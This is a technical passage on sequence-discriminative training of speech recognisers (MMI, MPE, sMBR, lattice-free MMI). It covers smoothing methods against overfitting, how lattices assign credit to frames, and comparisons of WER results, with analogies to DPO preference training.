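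Whether to fill a gap in the lattice or discard the frames depends on what caused the gap. Veselý and colleagues list three possible causes, which are that the search dropped the right path, the model fits the recording badly, or the transcript is wrong. They consider it reasonable to add the transcript to the lattice only if the search was at fault. If the transcriber typed "bad" for "bat", adding "bad" would make the gradient smaller but still train the model on the error. Discarding the frames makes it unnecessary to identify the cause, but it loses some difficult speech that was correctly labelled.

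DPO cannot fail in this particular way, because the chosen response is always on the list. Its weight shrinks as the pair separates.

Lattices remain incomplete even with the added arcs. *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* reports that even the largest practical lattices involve only about 3% of the acoustic model's states, but adds that this alone probably doesn't explain the overfitting. Computation was less of an obstacle by then. With a simple implementation on ordinary processors, sequence training could take twelve times as long as cross-entropy training. Su and colleagues used graphics processors to reduce the extra time to about 70%, not counting lattice generation.

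### Lattice-free MMI

The lattice-free MMI of 2016 sums over one phone graph shared by all utterances. To keep that graph small enough for a graphics processor, Povey and colleagues replaced the word language model with a four-gram model of phones, estimated from the training transcripts. This model allows only sequences of three phones that occur in the training data, and it uses a longer history in only 2,000 selected contexts. The graph for telephone speech had about 24,000 states and 220,000 transitions. They also cut the audio into chunks of about 1.5 seconds and computed the network's output every 30 milliseconds instead of every 10. A chunk then has 50 output frames, so a forward-backward pass over the graph covers about 11 million transitions. A graphics processor can do this quickly, and computing the denominator took less than 20% of the training time.

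The graph covers far more competitors than a lattice, including strings of phones that form no English words. It also avoids two problems described above. The competitors don't go out of date, because the posteriors always come from the current network. And the denominator always includes the correct transcript, because the paths for that transcript are a subset of the paths in the graph.

Povey and colleagues could therefore train a network with MMI from random initial values, without cross-entropy training first. They needed three regularisers to limit overfitting. They compared the result with cross-entropy training alone and with cross-entropy training followed by lattice-based sMBR.

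| Training speech | Hours | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, then sMBR | Lattice-free MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings, close microphones | 80 | 25.1% | 23.8% | 22.4% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 80 | 50.9% | 48.9% | 46.1% |
| TED talks | 118 | 12.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Telephone | 300 | 18.2% | 16.9% | 15.5% |
| Audiobooks | 1,000 | 4.97% | 4.56% | 4.28% |
| Telephone, larger set | 2,100 | 15.4% | 14.5% | 13.3% |

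Lattice-free MMI had the lowest WER on all six tasks. Apart from the TED talks, its relative improvement over sMBR was between 6% and 8%, with no clear trend as the amount of data changed. Part of this improvement came from the network rather than the competitors. On 300 hours of telephone speech, lattice-free MMI had a WER of 16.1% with the sMBR baseline's layer design and 15.5% with a deeper network. The gain over cross-entropy was 2.7 points for a feed-forward network, which uses a limited window of audio, but only 0.4 points for a bidirectional recurrent network, which uses the whole context.

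### Lattice-based and lattice-free training compared

Michel and colleagues set out to compare the two approaches with fewer other differences. They started every run from a recurrent network already trained with cross-entropy. For the lattice-free denominator, they used a word unigram model, ordinary three-state HMMs and whole utterances. Their graph for telephone speech had 660,000 transitions, three times as many as in the 2016 system. To fit the computation into memory, they stored only some steps of the forward pass and recomputed the rest when needed.

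On telephone speech, lattice-free MMI reached a WER of 14.2% and lattice-free sMBR 14.3%. On broadcasts, both reached 13.8%. Lattice-based sMBR did better, at 13.9% and 13.2% with its best language models, but much of its lead came from the language model. With a unigram, like the lattice-free systems, it reached 14.4% on telephone speech, slightly worse than lattice-free sMBR, and 13.5% on broadcasts. So one advantage of lattices is that they make it practical to weight competitors with a better language model.

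This is consistent with the 2016 results. Povey and colleagues found that applying lattice-based sMBR after lattice-free MMI lowered WER from 15.5% to 15.1%. Their largest gains came with feed-forward networks trained from scratch, and Michel and colleagues tested neither feed-forward networks nor training from scratch.

The silence problem returned in the lattice-free runs, this time because of the acoustic scale. With a scale of 0.1, a typical value for lattices, the share of silence frames grew during training, and WER on telephone speech reached 26.0%. With a scale of 0.2 it was 14.7%, and with no scaling 14.2%. The 2016 system used no acoustic scaling either. In the lattice-based runs, the share of silence stayed constant. Michel and colleagues attribute the difference to word boundaries, which a lattice fixes and the full graph leaves free. A small scale, which flattens the posterior,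 was therefore useful as long as the lattice had already excluded most of the bad alignments. The best value of $\beta$ in DPO may similarly depend on how the rejected responses were selected.

Lattice-free training took about as long as lattice-based MMI under these conditions. One pass over the telephone data took 34 hours, compared with 35 for lattice-based MMI, excluding the time to generate the lattices. Cross-entropy on whole utterances took 5 hours. Computing the numerator and denominator took about 85% of the time, so the speed of the 2016 method came from its small phone graph, short chunks and low frame rate.

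Later work applied the same criteria to end-to-end models. *Lattice-Free Sequence Discriminative Training for Phoneme-Based Neural Transducers* (2022) used them for transducers, which output phones or blanks as the audio comes in, and found a new bias toward long sequences. The language model multiplies in one probability for each phone, so long sequences contribute little to the denominator. Training therefore hardly lowers their probability, and the model tends to make it too high.

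Michel's thesis studies recognisers based on attention, which predict each symbol from the audio and the preceding symbols, and combines them with a separate language model during training. Normalising the combined score over whole sentences gives a form of MMI, which again needs an approximate denominator. Normalising over the possible next symbols needs no competing sentences, and it produced the same improvement in WER with hardly any extra training time. Most of the benefit came from suppressing the internal language model that such recognisers learn from their transcripts, and a correction during recognition achieved much the same. Sak and colleagues suspected in 2014 that recurrent networks learn a language model from the audio, and that sequence training should discourage this. If they were right, some of the gain from sequence training in these systems depends on having a separate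 language model, which has no counterpart in DPO.

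## Speech experiments: smoothing towards likelihood to stop overfitting

Povey and Woodland's 2002 experiments with MPE already used lattices, a unigram language model and acoustic scaling, but eight rounds of plain MPE on 68 hours of telephone speech still improved the criterion while making WER on new speech worse. I-smoothing fixed this by adding some likelihood statistics for each Gaussian. In the table, $\tau$ is the amount of smoothing.

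| Training | MPE criterion | Error on training speech, unigram lattices | Error on training speech, bigram | WER on new speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.66 | 41.8% | 26.3% | 46.6% |
| MPE, $\tau = 0$ | 0.80 | 28.5% | 25.5% | 50.7% |
| MPE, $\tau = 25$ | 0.81 | 26.2% | 20.0% | 43.1% |
| MPE, $\tau = 50$ | 0.79 | 27.9% | 20.6% | 43.1% |
| MPE, $\tau = 100$ | 0.77 | 29.9% | 21.6% | 43.3% |

The bigram column comes from running the recogniser on about two hours of the training recordings with a bigram language model in place of the unigram one. Plain MPE improved this result by only 0.8 points, compared with 6.3 points for MPE with $\tau = 25$. Plain MPE had trained on these recordings, so new speakers can't explain its small gain. Most of what it learned was useful only against competitors with unigram weights. A bigram model rules out many of those competitors anyway, and the changes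 that helped against them probably made other confusions worse. The bigram runs also searched beyond the stored lattices, but for the other models this changed the error rate by less than a point.

A discriminative criterion can overfit to its set of competitors as well as to its recordings. Unsmoothed MMI had less of this problem and reached 18.6% in the bigram test. A similar check on a DPO model would keep the training prompts and replace the rejected responses with new ones.

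### A fixed mix of likelihood and MMI

P. S. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proposed an early remedy, the H-criterion, in 1988. It mixes the two criteria in a fixed proportion $H$:

$$F_H = H\,F_{\text{MMI}} + (1-H)\,F_{\text{ML}}.$$

Smoothing takes almost no extra work, because the only change to the program is to scale down the denominator statistics. Likelihood training uses the numerator statistics alone, and MMI uses the numerator minus the denominator, so the mixture is the numerator minus $H$ times the denominator.

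In the earlier example of "bat" and "bad", without the acoustic scale, MMI gave the state of /t/ a gradient of +0.3, the state of /d/ −0.3, and the shared vowel zero. With $H = 0.7$, these become +0.51, −0.21 and +0.3. The vowel's gradient is no longer zero, so training keeps fitting the vowel to the recordings even though this does nothing to separate the two words.

Povey and Woodland tried several proportions on the 68-hour task and trained for eight rounds.

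| Share of MMI | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER, smaller test set | 44.2% | 44.0% | 44.1% | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| WER, larger test set | 44.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 44.2% | 44.9% |

The gains are small, and the best proportion differs between the test sets. Pure MMI, stopped at its best round, had already reached a WER of 43.7% on the smaller set and 44.3% on the larger one, so the mixture mainly removed the need to stop training at the right moment. Povey and Woodland (2002) concluded that the H-criterion had not reduced WER on large training sets but did help MMI converge without over-training.

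The mixture also kept the model's parameters closer to their likelihood-trained starting values. Their average distance from those values grew roughly in proportion to the share of MMI. Staying close to them can be useful because some methods for adapting a recogniser to a new speaker assume likelihood-trained parameters.

### I-smoothing

The H-criterion applies the same mixture to every parameter, but some Gaussians have far more data than others. Povey and Woodland's 68-hour model has about 74,000 Gaussians and an average of about 330 frames for each, and the rare ones get only a few. I-smoothing makes the mixture depend on the amount of data. It adds $\tau$ imaginary frames to each Gaussian's numerator, with the same mean and variance as the real frames that the correct transcripts assign to it. The new mean is then

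$$\mu = \frac{\theta^{\text{num}} - \theta^{\text{den}} + D\,\mu_{\text{old}} + \tau\,\mu_{\text{ML}}}{\gamma^{\text{num}} - \gamma^{\text{den}} + D + \tau}.$$

- $\gamma^{\text{num}}$ and $\gamma^{\text{den}}$ are the Gaussian's numerator and denominator counts, summed over all frames.
- $\theta^{\text{num}}$ and $\theta^{\text{den}}$ are the sums of the frames' values, weighted in the same way.
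- $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the current mean, and $D$ is a constant that limits the size of the step. It is usually one or two times $\gamma^{\text{den}}$, or more if the variance would otherwise turn negative.
- $\mu_{\text{ML}}$ is the mean of the frames that the correct transcripts assign to the Gaussian.

For example, MMI training might start with two Gaussians, one with 20 numerator frames and the other with 2,000. For both, the current mean and the likelihood mean are 5, the denominator frames average 6, and $D$ is twice the denominator count.

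| | Rare Gaussian | Frequent Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator count | 20 | 2,000 |
| Denominator count | 15 | 1,500 |
| $D$ | 30 | 3,000 |
| New mean, $\tau = 0$ | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| New mean, $\tau = 100$ | 4.89 | 4.58 |

Without smoothing, both means move by 0.43, even though the rare Gaussian's estimate comes from only a fifth of a second of speech. With $\tau = 100$, the rare Gaussian's mean moves about a quarter of that distance, and the frequent Gaussian's mean moves 97% of it.

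The constants $D$ and $\tau$ both hold the mean back. $D$ pulls it towards its latest value, so it can still drift any distance over many rounds. $\tau$ pulls it towards the likelihood estimate in every round. In language-model training, the clipping in GRPO resembles $D$ because it limits movement from a recent copy of the model, while a penalty for leaving a fixed reference model resembles $\tau$.

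Povey, Gales and colleagues, in *MMI-MAP and MPE-MAP for Acoustic Model Adaptation*, interpret I-smoothing as a prior, a statement made before training about which parameter values are plausible. The log-prior is the log-likelihood of the $\tau$ imaginary frames. For the mean of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, this amounts to adding

$$-\frac{\tau}{2\sigma^2}\,(\mu - \mu_{\text{ML}})^2$$

to the training criterion. The penalty has the same strength for every amount of data, while the discriminative term grows with the number of frames, so the data outweigh the prior wherever there are enough of them.

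If a Gaussian has very little data, its likelihood estimate is also an unreliable centre for the prior. To adapt a model to a new kind of speech, Povey, Gales and colleagues therefore centred the prior on a compromise between the old model and the likelihood estimate from the new data. They used this method to turn a general broadcast-news model into separate models for men and women. The general model, trained with MPE, had a WER of 15.0%. Further MPE training on each gender's data with ordinary I-smoothing lowered it to 14.8%, and moving the centre of the prior lowered it to 14.5%.

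In a second experiment, they adapted a telephone-conversation model to voicemail messages. When the original model had been trained with MMI, adapting it by likelihood undid part of the benefit of MMI, and undid more of it as the amount of adaptation data grew, but discriminative adaptation kept the benefit.

Preference optimization also uses an anchor, since DPO measures change from the reference model. But $\beta$ is the same for every prompt and response, regardless of how much data is relevant to each. I-smoothing penalises the movement of each parameter separately, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios.

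### Why MPE needs more smoothing than MMI

According to the slides for the 2002 paper, I-smoothing is essential for MPE but helps MMI only slightly. With $\tau = 200$, it improved MMI from 44.3% to 43.8% on the 68-hour task and from 41.8% to 41.4% with 265 hours. *Minimum Phone Error* (Povey and Woodland, 2002), another set of slides, reports that I-smoothing improved MMI on only some tasks and that MPE gave little improvement without it.

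The difference probably comes from the numerator. MMI's numerator contains every frame of the correct transcript, so each update already includes the full likelihood statistics. MPE's numerator contains only lattice segments that are more accurate than average, weighted by how much more accurate they are. If all the hypotheses passing through a segment are about equally good, that segment contributes almost nothing. A Gaussian's new mean can therefore depend on small, noisy counts. MPE counts are usually well below one per frame, so $\tau = 50$ is at least as strong for MPE as $\tau = 200$ is for MMI, according to Povey and Woodland.

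Later systems kept this smoothing. In *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*, Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues (2006) used $\tau = 200$ for MMI training on 2,100 hours of speech, where the average Gaussian had a count of about 1,000. For MPE, they smoothed towards MMI estimates instead of likelihood estimates, so the anchor can come from an earlier discriminative stage.

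### F-smoothing for neural networks

I-smoothing works with the counts of individual Gaussians, which a neural network doesn't have. In 2013, Su and colleagues introduced F-smoothing, which goes back to a fixed mixture and uses frame-level cross-entropy as the likelihood part:

$$J = (1-H)\,J_{\text{CE}} + H\,J_{\text{seq}}.$$

$J_{\text{seq}}$ is MMI or another sequence criterion. According to *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training*, frame-to-sequence ratios between 1:4 and 1:10 often work, which correspond to values of $H$ between 0.8 and 0.91. F-smoothing lowered WER by 0.6 points on 300 hours of telephone speech, a relative reduction of 4%. It also made the result less sensitive to the learning rate.

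The runaway silence described earlier shows how the frame term can help. Suppose the network has begun to drift towards silence and gives silence a probability of 0.6 on a frame that belongs to /t/. If the lattice contains no silence at that point, silence has zero occupancy in both the numerator and the denominator, so the MMI gradient on its output is zero and does not correct the mistake. The frame term, cross-entropy, compares the label with the network's own output for every state, including those the lattice omits. Its gradient on the silence output is −0.6, of which −0.12 remains in the mixture when $H = 0.8$.

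The textbook chapter suggests another cause of the overfitting besides sparse lattices. Sequences vary in many more ways than single frames, so a posterior distribution over sequences estimated from the training set is less likely than one over frames to match new speech. If so, F-smoothing and a weak language model both help by bringing the sequence criterion closer to the frame criterion.

Sainath, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) also used the mixture to save time, in *Annealed f-Smoothing as a Mechanism to Speed up Neural Network Training*. They tried different ways of combining cross-entropy with sMBR during the sequence stage, and cut total training steps by up to 25% with almost no increase in WER.

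### Three regularisers for lattice-free MMI

Lattice-free MMI does not omit the competitors whose absence from lattices causes runaway silence, but its first version still overfitted. Povey and colleagues tested every combination of their three regularisers on 300 hours of telephone speech.

The first is cross-entropy, applied to a separate output branch rather than through F-smoothing. This branch has its own output layer and its own copy of the last hidden layer. Its cross-entropy loss has a weight of 0.1 and also trains the layers that the two branches share. The recogniser does not need the extra branch after training.

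The second penalises large outputs by subtracting $0.00025$ times the sum of the squared outputs $y_i$ from the criterion at each frame. The third, called a leaky HMM, adds a small probability at each frame of moving from any state in the phone graph to any other, so that the influence of the preceding context gradually fades.

| Regularisers | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 16.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 15.9% |
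| Output penalty | 15.9% |
| Leaky HMM | 16.4% |
| Cross-entropy and output penalty | 15.7% |
| Cross-entropy and leaky HMM | 15.7% |
| Output penalty and leaky HMM | 15.8% |
| All three | 15.6% |

The three separate gains add up to 2.2 points, but the combination gave 1.2, so the table doesn't support Povey and colleagues' description of the gains as largely additive. Cross-entropy and the output penalty each gave three-quarters of the combined gain when used alone, which suggests that they correct much the same fault.

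The output penalty's success seems to conflict with the textbook chapter, which reports that ordinary L1 and L2 regularisation does not help. Those methods penalise the absolute or squared size of the network's weights, which pulls them towards zero. Sequence training starts from a good cross-entropy model, so this pull affects the network's useful weights as well as its harmful changes. I-smoothing also uses a squared penalty on parameters, but centres it on the likelihood estimate. Sak and colleagues mention a similar option for networks, an L2 penalty centred on the initial network, but didn't use it.

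The output penalty acts on the scores instead. Suppose the correct state's output at a frame is +5 and its only competitor's is −5. The correct state's posterior is already above 0.9999, so widening the gap from 10 to 100 would raise its log posterior by less than 0.0001 but raise the penalty from 0.0125 to 1.25. Once the states are well separated, pushing their scores further apart therefore adds more to the penalty than to the log posterior. The two findings also come from different settings, since the textbook's advice concerns fine-tuning with lattices and Povey and colleagues trained from random initial values.

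Cross-entropy terms soon became routine. Microsoft's telephone-speech system in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) used cross-entropy regularisation during lattice-free MMI training, even though the network had already completed cross-entropy training. *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (2019) describes sMBR training with a cross-entropy smoothing factor of 0.1, a lower learning rate and early stopping.

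### Starting points, learning rates and stopping

Most of these systems began sequence training after likelihood or cross-entropy training had brought the model close to its best. Sak and colleagues tested whether this was necessary by switching to sequence training at different points. Each run in the table then used MMI or sMBR for about three days, without smoothing.

| WER of the cross-entropy model at the switch | 15.9% | 14.9% | 12.0% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
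|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER after MMI | 13.8% | 12.0% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| WER after sMBR | – | – | 10.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |

Sequence training helped whenever models switched to it, and often improved them faster than more cross-entropy training would have, but the best results came only from switching after cross-entropy had converged. Some of the advantage of switching late came from longer total training. Sak and colleagues suggest that the result may justify mixing the two losses. Lattice-free MMI is the exception that needs no cross-entropy stage, but its best version trains with a cross-entropy branch throughout.

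Sequence training also needs a low learning rate, because the model is already good and overfits easily. The textbook chapter recommends a rate close to the one at the end of cross-entropy training. Veselý and colleagues started cross-entropy training at 0.008 and used 0.00001 for all their sequence criteria. Reducing the rate further during training did not help.

Early stopping is the simplest safeguard, and Povey and Woodland describe it as normal practice for MMI. It usually loses little of the improvement. In the broadcast experiments of Michel and colleagues, lattice-based MMI made most of its improvement within a fraction of one pass through the data. But their lattice-free run became worse than the cross-entropy model before it became better, so stopping at the first rise in WER would have missed the gain.

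Measuring WER on held-out speech is a reliable way to decide when to stop training, but it requires running the recogniser repeatedly. The training criterion is no use for this, since it kept rising in every failure described here. The criterion on held-out speech is unreliable too, because in Sak and colleagues' MMI run it kept improving while WER got worse.

Frame accuracy is a warning sign that takes less computation to check. It is the share of frames on which the network, without a language model or a search, gives the correct state the highest score. *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* describes how, in typical overfitting, the sequence criterion keeps improving while frame accuracy drops sharply. In DPO, the log-probability of the chosen response can serve the same purpose, since it measures the fit to good examples separately from the contrast with rejected ones.

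However, a fall in frame accuracy does not prove harm. Sak and colleagues found that giving a feed-forward network more acoustic context raised its frame accuracy but could make WER worse. Their recurrent networks had frame accuracies about 10 points higher than their feed-forward ones, but WER differed much less. Recurrent networks may learn a language model from the audio. If part of their advantage in frame accuracy comes from that language model, losing that part in sequence training would be harmless.

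### Smoothing in end-to-end recognisers

Not all later results favour a likelihood term. *Early Stage LM Integration Using Local and Global Log-Linear Combination* (2020) calls cross-entropy smoothing invaluable for recognisers that combine a network with an HMM, and tests it on an attention-based recogniser trained with MMI. It applies the smoothing by scaling the denominator, as for the H-criterion. Every scale below one made recognition worse, and scales above one made training diverge quickly. MMI without smoothing clearly beat cross-entropy.

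By contrast, Prabhavalkar and colleagues' version of MWER training for attention-based models adds cross-entropy to the expected number of word errors, and the results show that this term is important, according to the survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025).

The two findings fit the earlier contrast between MMI and MPE. MMI always raises the probability of the correct transcript directly, and it needed little or no smoothing in either kind of system. MWER, like MPE, rewards whichever hypotheses are better than average. If the correct transcript isn't among them, only the cross-entropy term raises its probability. But the evidence covers only two kinds of recogniser, so the pattern may not generalise, and MMI with feed-forward networks did benefit from F-smoothing.

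*Contrastive Training with LLM-generated Near-Misses for Robust Code-Switching Speech Recognition* (2026) fine-tunes a recogniser on speech that switches between languages. A language model writes wrong transcripts that sound like the correct one, and a ranking loss trains the recogniser to prefer the correct transcript. The training loss still includes cross-entropy on the correct transcript, which the paper calls an anchor. A ranking loss alone can improve while the correct transcript becomes less probable, as long as the wrong transcript's probability falls faster. The anchor penalises any fall in the correct transcript's probability.

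## Speech experiments: credit for frames, phones and whole sentences

A transcript is right or wrong as a whole, but training changes an acoustic model through its scores for single frames. A misrecognised consonant may take up fewer than ten of the 300 or so frames in a three-second utterance. If "bat" and "bad" are the only hypotheses, you can easily see which frames' scores should change. But a lattice can hold millions of hypotheses, so a training program must work out each frame's share of the credit without listing each one.

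### How a lattice distributes credit

The standard method is the forward-backward algorithm, which Macherey sets out for lattices. It gives each arc $q$ two sums. The forward sum adds up the scores of all partial paths from the start of the lattice to the end of the arc, and the backward sum adds up the scores of all ways to continue from there:

$$\text{fwd}(q) = p_q \sum_{r \to q} \text{fwd}(r), \qquad \text{bwd}(q) = \sum_{q \to r} p_r\,\text{bwd}(r).$$

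Here $p_q$ is the arc's own score, which combines its scaled acoustic likelihood with the language model's probability, and $r \to q$ means that arc $r$ leads directly into arc $q$. Multiplying the two sums and dividing by the total score of all paths gives the arc's posterior, $\gamma_q$. The amount of computation depends on the number of arcs and the connections between them, not on the number of paths.

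The extra pass that MPE needs runs in both directions and carries along the average number of correct phones before and after each arc. The MPE arc occupancy, as Povey and Woodland call it, has the same form as the earlier gradient for a state:

$$\gamma^{\text{MPE}}_q = \gamma_q\,\big(\bar A(q) - \bar A\big),$$

where $\bar A(q)$ is the average accuracy of the paths through arc $q$ and $\bar A$ is the average over all paths.

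For example, suppose the speaker says "bat". In the lattice, /b/ (score 3) and /k/ (1) both lead to the vowel /ae/ (1), which leads to either /t/ (3) or /d/ (2). A separate path contains the three phones of "pick", with scores of 5, 1 and 1. Multiplying the scores along each path gives 9 for "bat", 6 for "bad", 3 for "cat", 2 for "cad" and 5 for "pick", for a total of 25.

The forward sum for /t/ is 3 × 1 × (3 + 1) = 12. Nothing follows it, so its backward sum is 1 and its posterior is 12/25 = 0.48. Every path through /t/ has the right vowel and last consonant, and three-quarters of them by weight also have the right first consonant, so their average accuracy is 2.75. The average over the whole lattice is 1.88. The MPE occupancy of /t/ is 0.48 × (2.75 − 1.88) = 0.42.

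| Arc | Posterior | Average accuracy of its paths | MPE occupancy | MMI signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /b/ | 0.60 | 2.60 | +0.43 | +0.40 |
| /k/ at the start | 0.20 | 1.60 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| /ae/ | 0.80 | 2.35 | +0.38 | +0.20 |
| /t/ | 0.48 | 2.75 | +0.42 | +0.52 |
| /d/ | 0.32 | 1.75 | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| each phone of "pick" | 0.20 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.20 |

The MMI signal is the numerator minus the posterior. MMI strongly penalises /d/, the strongest competitor at the end of the word, but MPE barely penalises it because the paths through /d/ contain nearly as many correct phones as the average path. Under MPE, correct neighbouring phones therefore reduce the penalty on a wrong phone.

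This effect disappears if the lattice has no "pick". The MPE occupancies are then +0.19 for /b/, −0.19 for /k/, zero for the vowel, +0.24 for /t/ and −0.24 for /d/. Every path now goes through the same vowel, so the choice of first consonant doesn't affect the credit for the last one. In general, when all paths meet at a point, choices on one side of it don't affect the credit on the other.

A forward-backward pass inside each arc divides each frame among the states of the phone. Multiplying these shares by the arc's signal gives the signal for each state at each frame. For MMI, Woodland and Povey tried keeping each phone's start and end times from the lattice and letting them move, typically by up to 50 milliseconds. Neither version had a consistently lower WER, but the one with fixed times typically ran about twice as fast.

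DPO cannot divide credit this way because the two responses it compares rarely share anything after their opening words. Later token-level losses address this limit.

### Scoring a phone without aligning the sentence

The example assumes that each arc has its own accuracy. But the number of errors in a hypothesis depends on how the whole hypothesis lines up with the correct transcript, and Macherey notes that no efficient way is known to split this calculation over the arcs of a lattice. Povey and Woodland approximate an arc's accuracy from its overlap in time with the correct phones. If the arc overlaps with a fraction $e$ of a correct phone's duration, it scores $-1 + 2e$ for the same phone and $-1 + e$ for a different one. An arc that overlaps with several correct phones gets the highest of these scores.

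In their illustration, the correct phones are a, b, c and the hypothesis is a, b, b, d. Two phones are correct, one is a substitution and one is an insertion, so the exact accuracy is 2 − 1 = 1. The approximate scores are 1.0, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.15, which add up to 0.85. The approximation never exceeds the exact value, but it can lower a correct phone's score just because its timing is off.

### Frame discrimination

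Frame discrimination, which lets every HMM state compete at every frame, avoids the lattice altogether. Povey and Woodland, in *Frame Discrimination Training of HMMs for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (1999), replace MMI's sum over whole sequences with a separate sum at each frame:

$$\prod_t \sum_q P(q)\,p(x_t \mid q),$$

where $q$ now stands for a state and $P(q)$ for its frequency in the training data. The numerator still comes from the correct transcript. The longer technical report of the same title by Povey and Woodland gives the reason for this choice. The competitors at a frame should depend less on its particular context and be more typical of the language as a whole, so that the model generalises better to new speech.

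A large system has tens of thousands of Gaussians, too many to evaluate at every frame. Povey and Woodland therefore linked each Gaussian to its most similar neighbours and searched along the links, starting from the best Gaussians of the previous frame. In a system with 9,500 Gaussians, the search evaluated 3.7% of them and lost only 0.004 in log-likelihood per frame. Training took about five times as long as likelihood training, compared with 15 to 20 times for the lattice-based MMI of the time.

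Frame discrimination lowered WER on Resource Management, a task with a 1,000-word vocabulary, from 8.44% to 6.73% for a model with one Gaussian per state, and from 4.10% to 3.76% with six. On business news, Povey and Woodland compared frame discrimination with lattice-based MMI results published in 1997 for similar models. With 12 Gaussians per state, frame discrimination reduced errors by 3.3% and 1.1% on the two test sets. The older MMI system reduced errors by 0.6% on one test set and increased them by 1.2% on the other.

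The comparison looked very different two years later, when Povey and Woodland retrained the same models with an improved version of MMI. The table shows WER on one of the two test sets.

| Gaussians per state | MLE | Frame discrimination | Improved MMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.64% | 14.32% | 13.16% |
| 2 | 13.19% | 12.04% | 11.31% |
| 4 | 11.25% | 10.84% | 10.59% |
| 12 | 9.96% | 9.85% | 9.40% |

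MMI outperformed frame discrimination at every model size on both test sets. The 1997 version of MMI had used a bigram language model, no acoustic scaling and different alignment and update procedures. With a bigram and no acoustic scaling, even the largest new MMI model only matched frame discrimination on average. So a wider range of competitors helped, but MMI training could include that range without discarding word and phone order.

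The first comparison had also favoured frame discrimination because the 1997 MMI system lacked changes to the constant that limits the step size. According to the technical report, these changes were essential to get any improvement from frame discrimination. Frame discrimination had also lost its speed advantage by 2001, when a round took about three times as long as a round of MMI, not counting the time to make lattices.

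The method worked less well on harder speech. On telephone conversations, where it had done worse than MMI, it did not improve on likelihood training until Povey and Woodland added acoustic scaling. For broadcast news, *The 1998 HTK Broadcast News Transcription System* reports that training improved the frame discrimination criterion considerably but gave results very similar to those of likelihood training. Woodland, Hain and colleagues left the method out of their evaluation system. Lattice-free MMI later succeeded with a denominator that also contained no words, but its phone model kept the order of the phones.

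### Sentences, words or phones

A designer who uses a lattice to assign credit to frames still has to choose which errors to count. Minimum word error (MWE) training, a forerunner of MWER, is MPE with words in place of phones, so it counts the same kind of errors as evaluations do. Povey and Woodland compared MWE with MPE on 68 hours of telephone speech and concluded that MWE reduces training error more but generalises less well. MWE had an error rate of 25.9% on the training lattices, against 27.9% for MPE, but 43.3% on new speech, against 43.1%.

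However, this comparison used less smoothing for MWE ($\tau = 25$) than for MPE ($\tau = 50$), and less smoothing lowers training error by itself. In the earlier smoothing table, the MPE model with $\tau = 25$ had 26.2% error on the training lattices and 43.1% on new speech, so most of MWE's advantage in training came from the smoothing. With a bigram language model, the recogniser made slightly fewer errors on the training recordings after MPE training (20.0%) than after MWE training (20.2%). It is safer to conclude that counting words instead of phones made almost no difference.

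They also tried a stricter count, in which a phone is correct only if its neighbours are correct too. With $\tau = 100$, this lowered the error rate on the training lattices from 29.9% to 28.5%, but the error rate on new speech was 43.4% instead of 43.3%.

MCE, which counts whole-sentence errors, divides credit less evenly. It scales every MMI signal in an utterance by the posterior of the complete correct transcript, which is 0.36 in the lattice above, so the weight of a frame depends on how well the model recognises words several seconds away. This is why the weight fell when ten utterances were joined into one in the earlier example. With slope 1, joining them divided the weight on each part by about 7.5. A gentler slope reduces this factor, which falls to about 4.5 as the slope approaches zero.

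Povey and Woodland considered MCE hard to implement with lattices, but Macherey implemented it this way in what the thesis describes as the first successful large-scale version. It worked best with very gentle slopes. On broadcast news, a slope of 1 gave a WER of 22.81%, the same as likelihood training, while slopes of 0.001 and below gave between 22.11% and 22.15%. A steep slope makes the loss close to a count of wrong sentences, but it probably also leaves almost every utterance on a flat part of the curve, where the gradient is near zero.

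Macherey then compared the criteria using a single program. The table shows WER on the male speakers of a broadcast news test set. One model uses one set of variances for all its Gaussians, and the other has several sets.

| Criterion | Errors counted | Shared variances | Separate variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | none | 23.39% | 22.81% |
| MMI | sentences | 22.09% | 22.09% |
| MCE | sentences | 22.05% | 22.00% |
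| MCE, strongest competitor only | sentences | 22.79% | 22.58% |
| MWE | words | 22.35% | 22.28% |
| MPE | phones | 22.37% | 22.27% |

The two sentence-level criteria did slightly better here than the word and phone criteria, even though the latter match WER more closely. On read news with a 5,000-word vocabulary, MWE was narrowly ahead with an error rate of 3.74%, against 3.78% for MCE, 3.83% for MMI and 4.19% for likelihood training. Macherey found no significant difference between MCE and MWE on that task.

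The fourth row of the table matters more for preference training. When Macherey replaced the sum over competitors in MCE with the single strongest one, more than half of the improvement was lost, or 0.6 to 0.7 points. Switching from sentences to words or phones lost at most 0.3 points. DPO also trains against one competitor at a time, the rejected response, which may not be the strongest.

### Four criteria and a realigned baseline

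By 2013, researchers had applied these criteria to neural networks but disagreed about which was best. Some recommended sMBR, while others had found MMI better than MPE. Veselý and colleagues compared the criteria on 300 hours of telephone speech, using the same toolkit and starting network for each. The table shows results on the study's development set, whereas the earlier figures came from its test set. Half of the development set is CallHome calls, which are harder to recognise partly because more of the speakers have foreign accents.

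| Model and training | Switchboard calls | CallHome calls | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians, boosted MMI | 18.6% | 33.0% | 25.8% |
| Network, cross-entropy | 14.2% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Network, then MMI | 12.9% | 24.6% | 18.8% |
| Network, then boosted MMI | 12.9% | 24.5% | 18.7% |
| Network, then MPE | 12.9% | 24.1% | 18.5% |
| Network, then sMBR | 12.6% | 24.1% | 18.4% |

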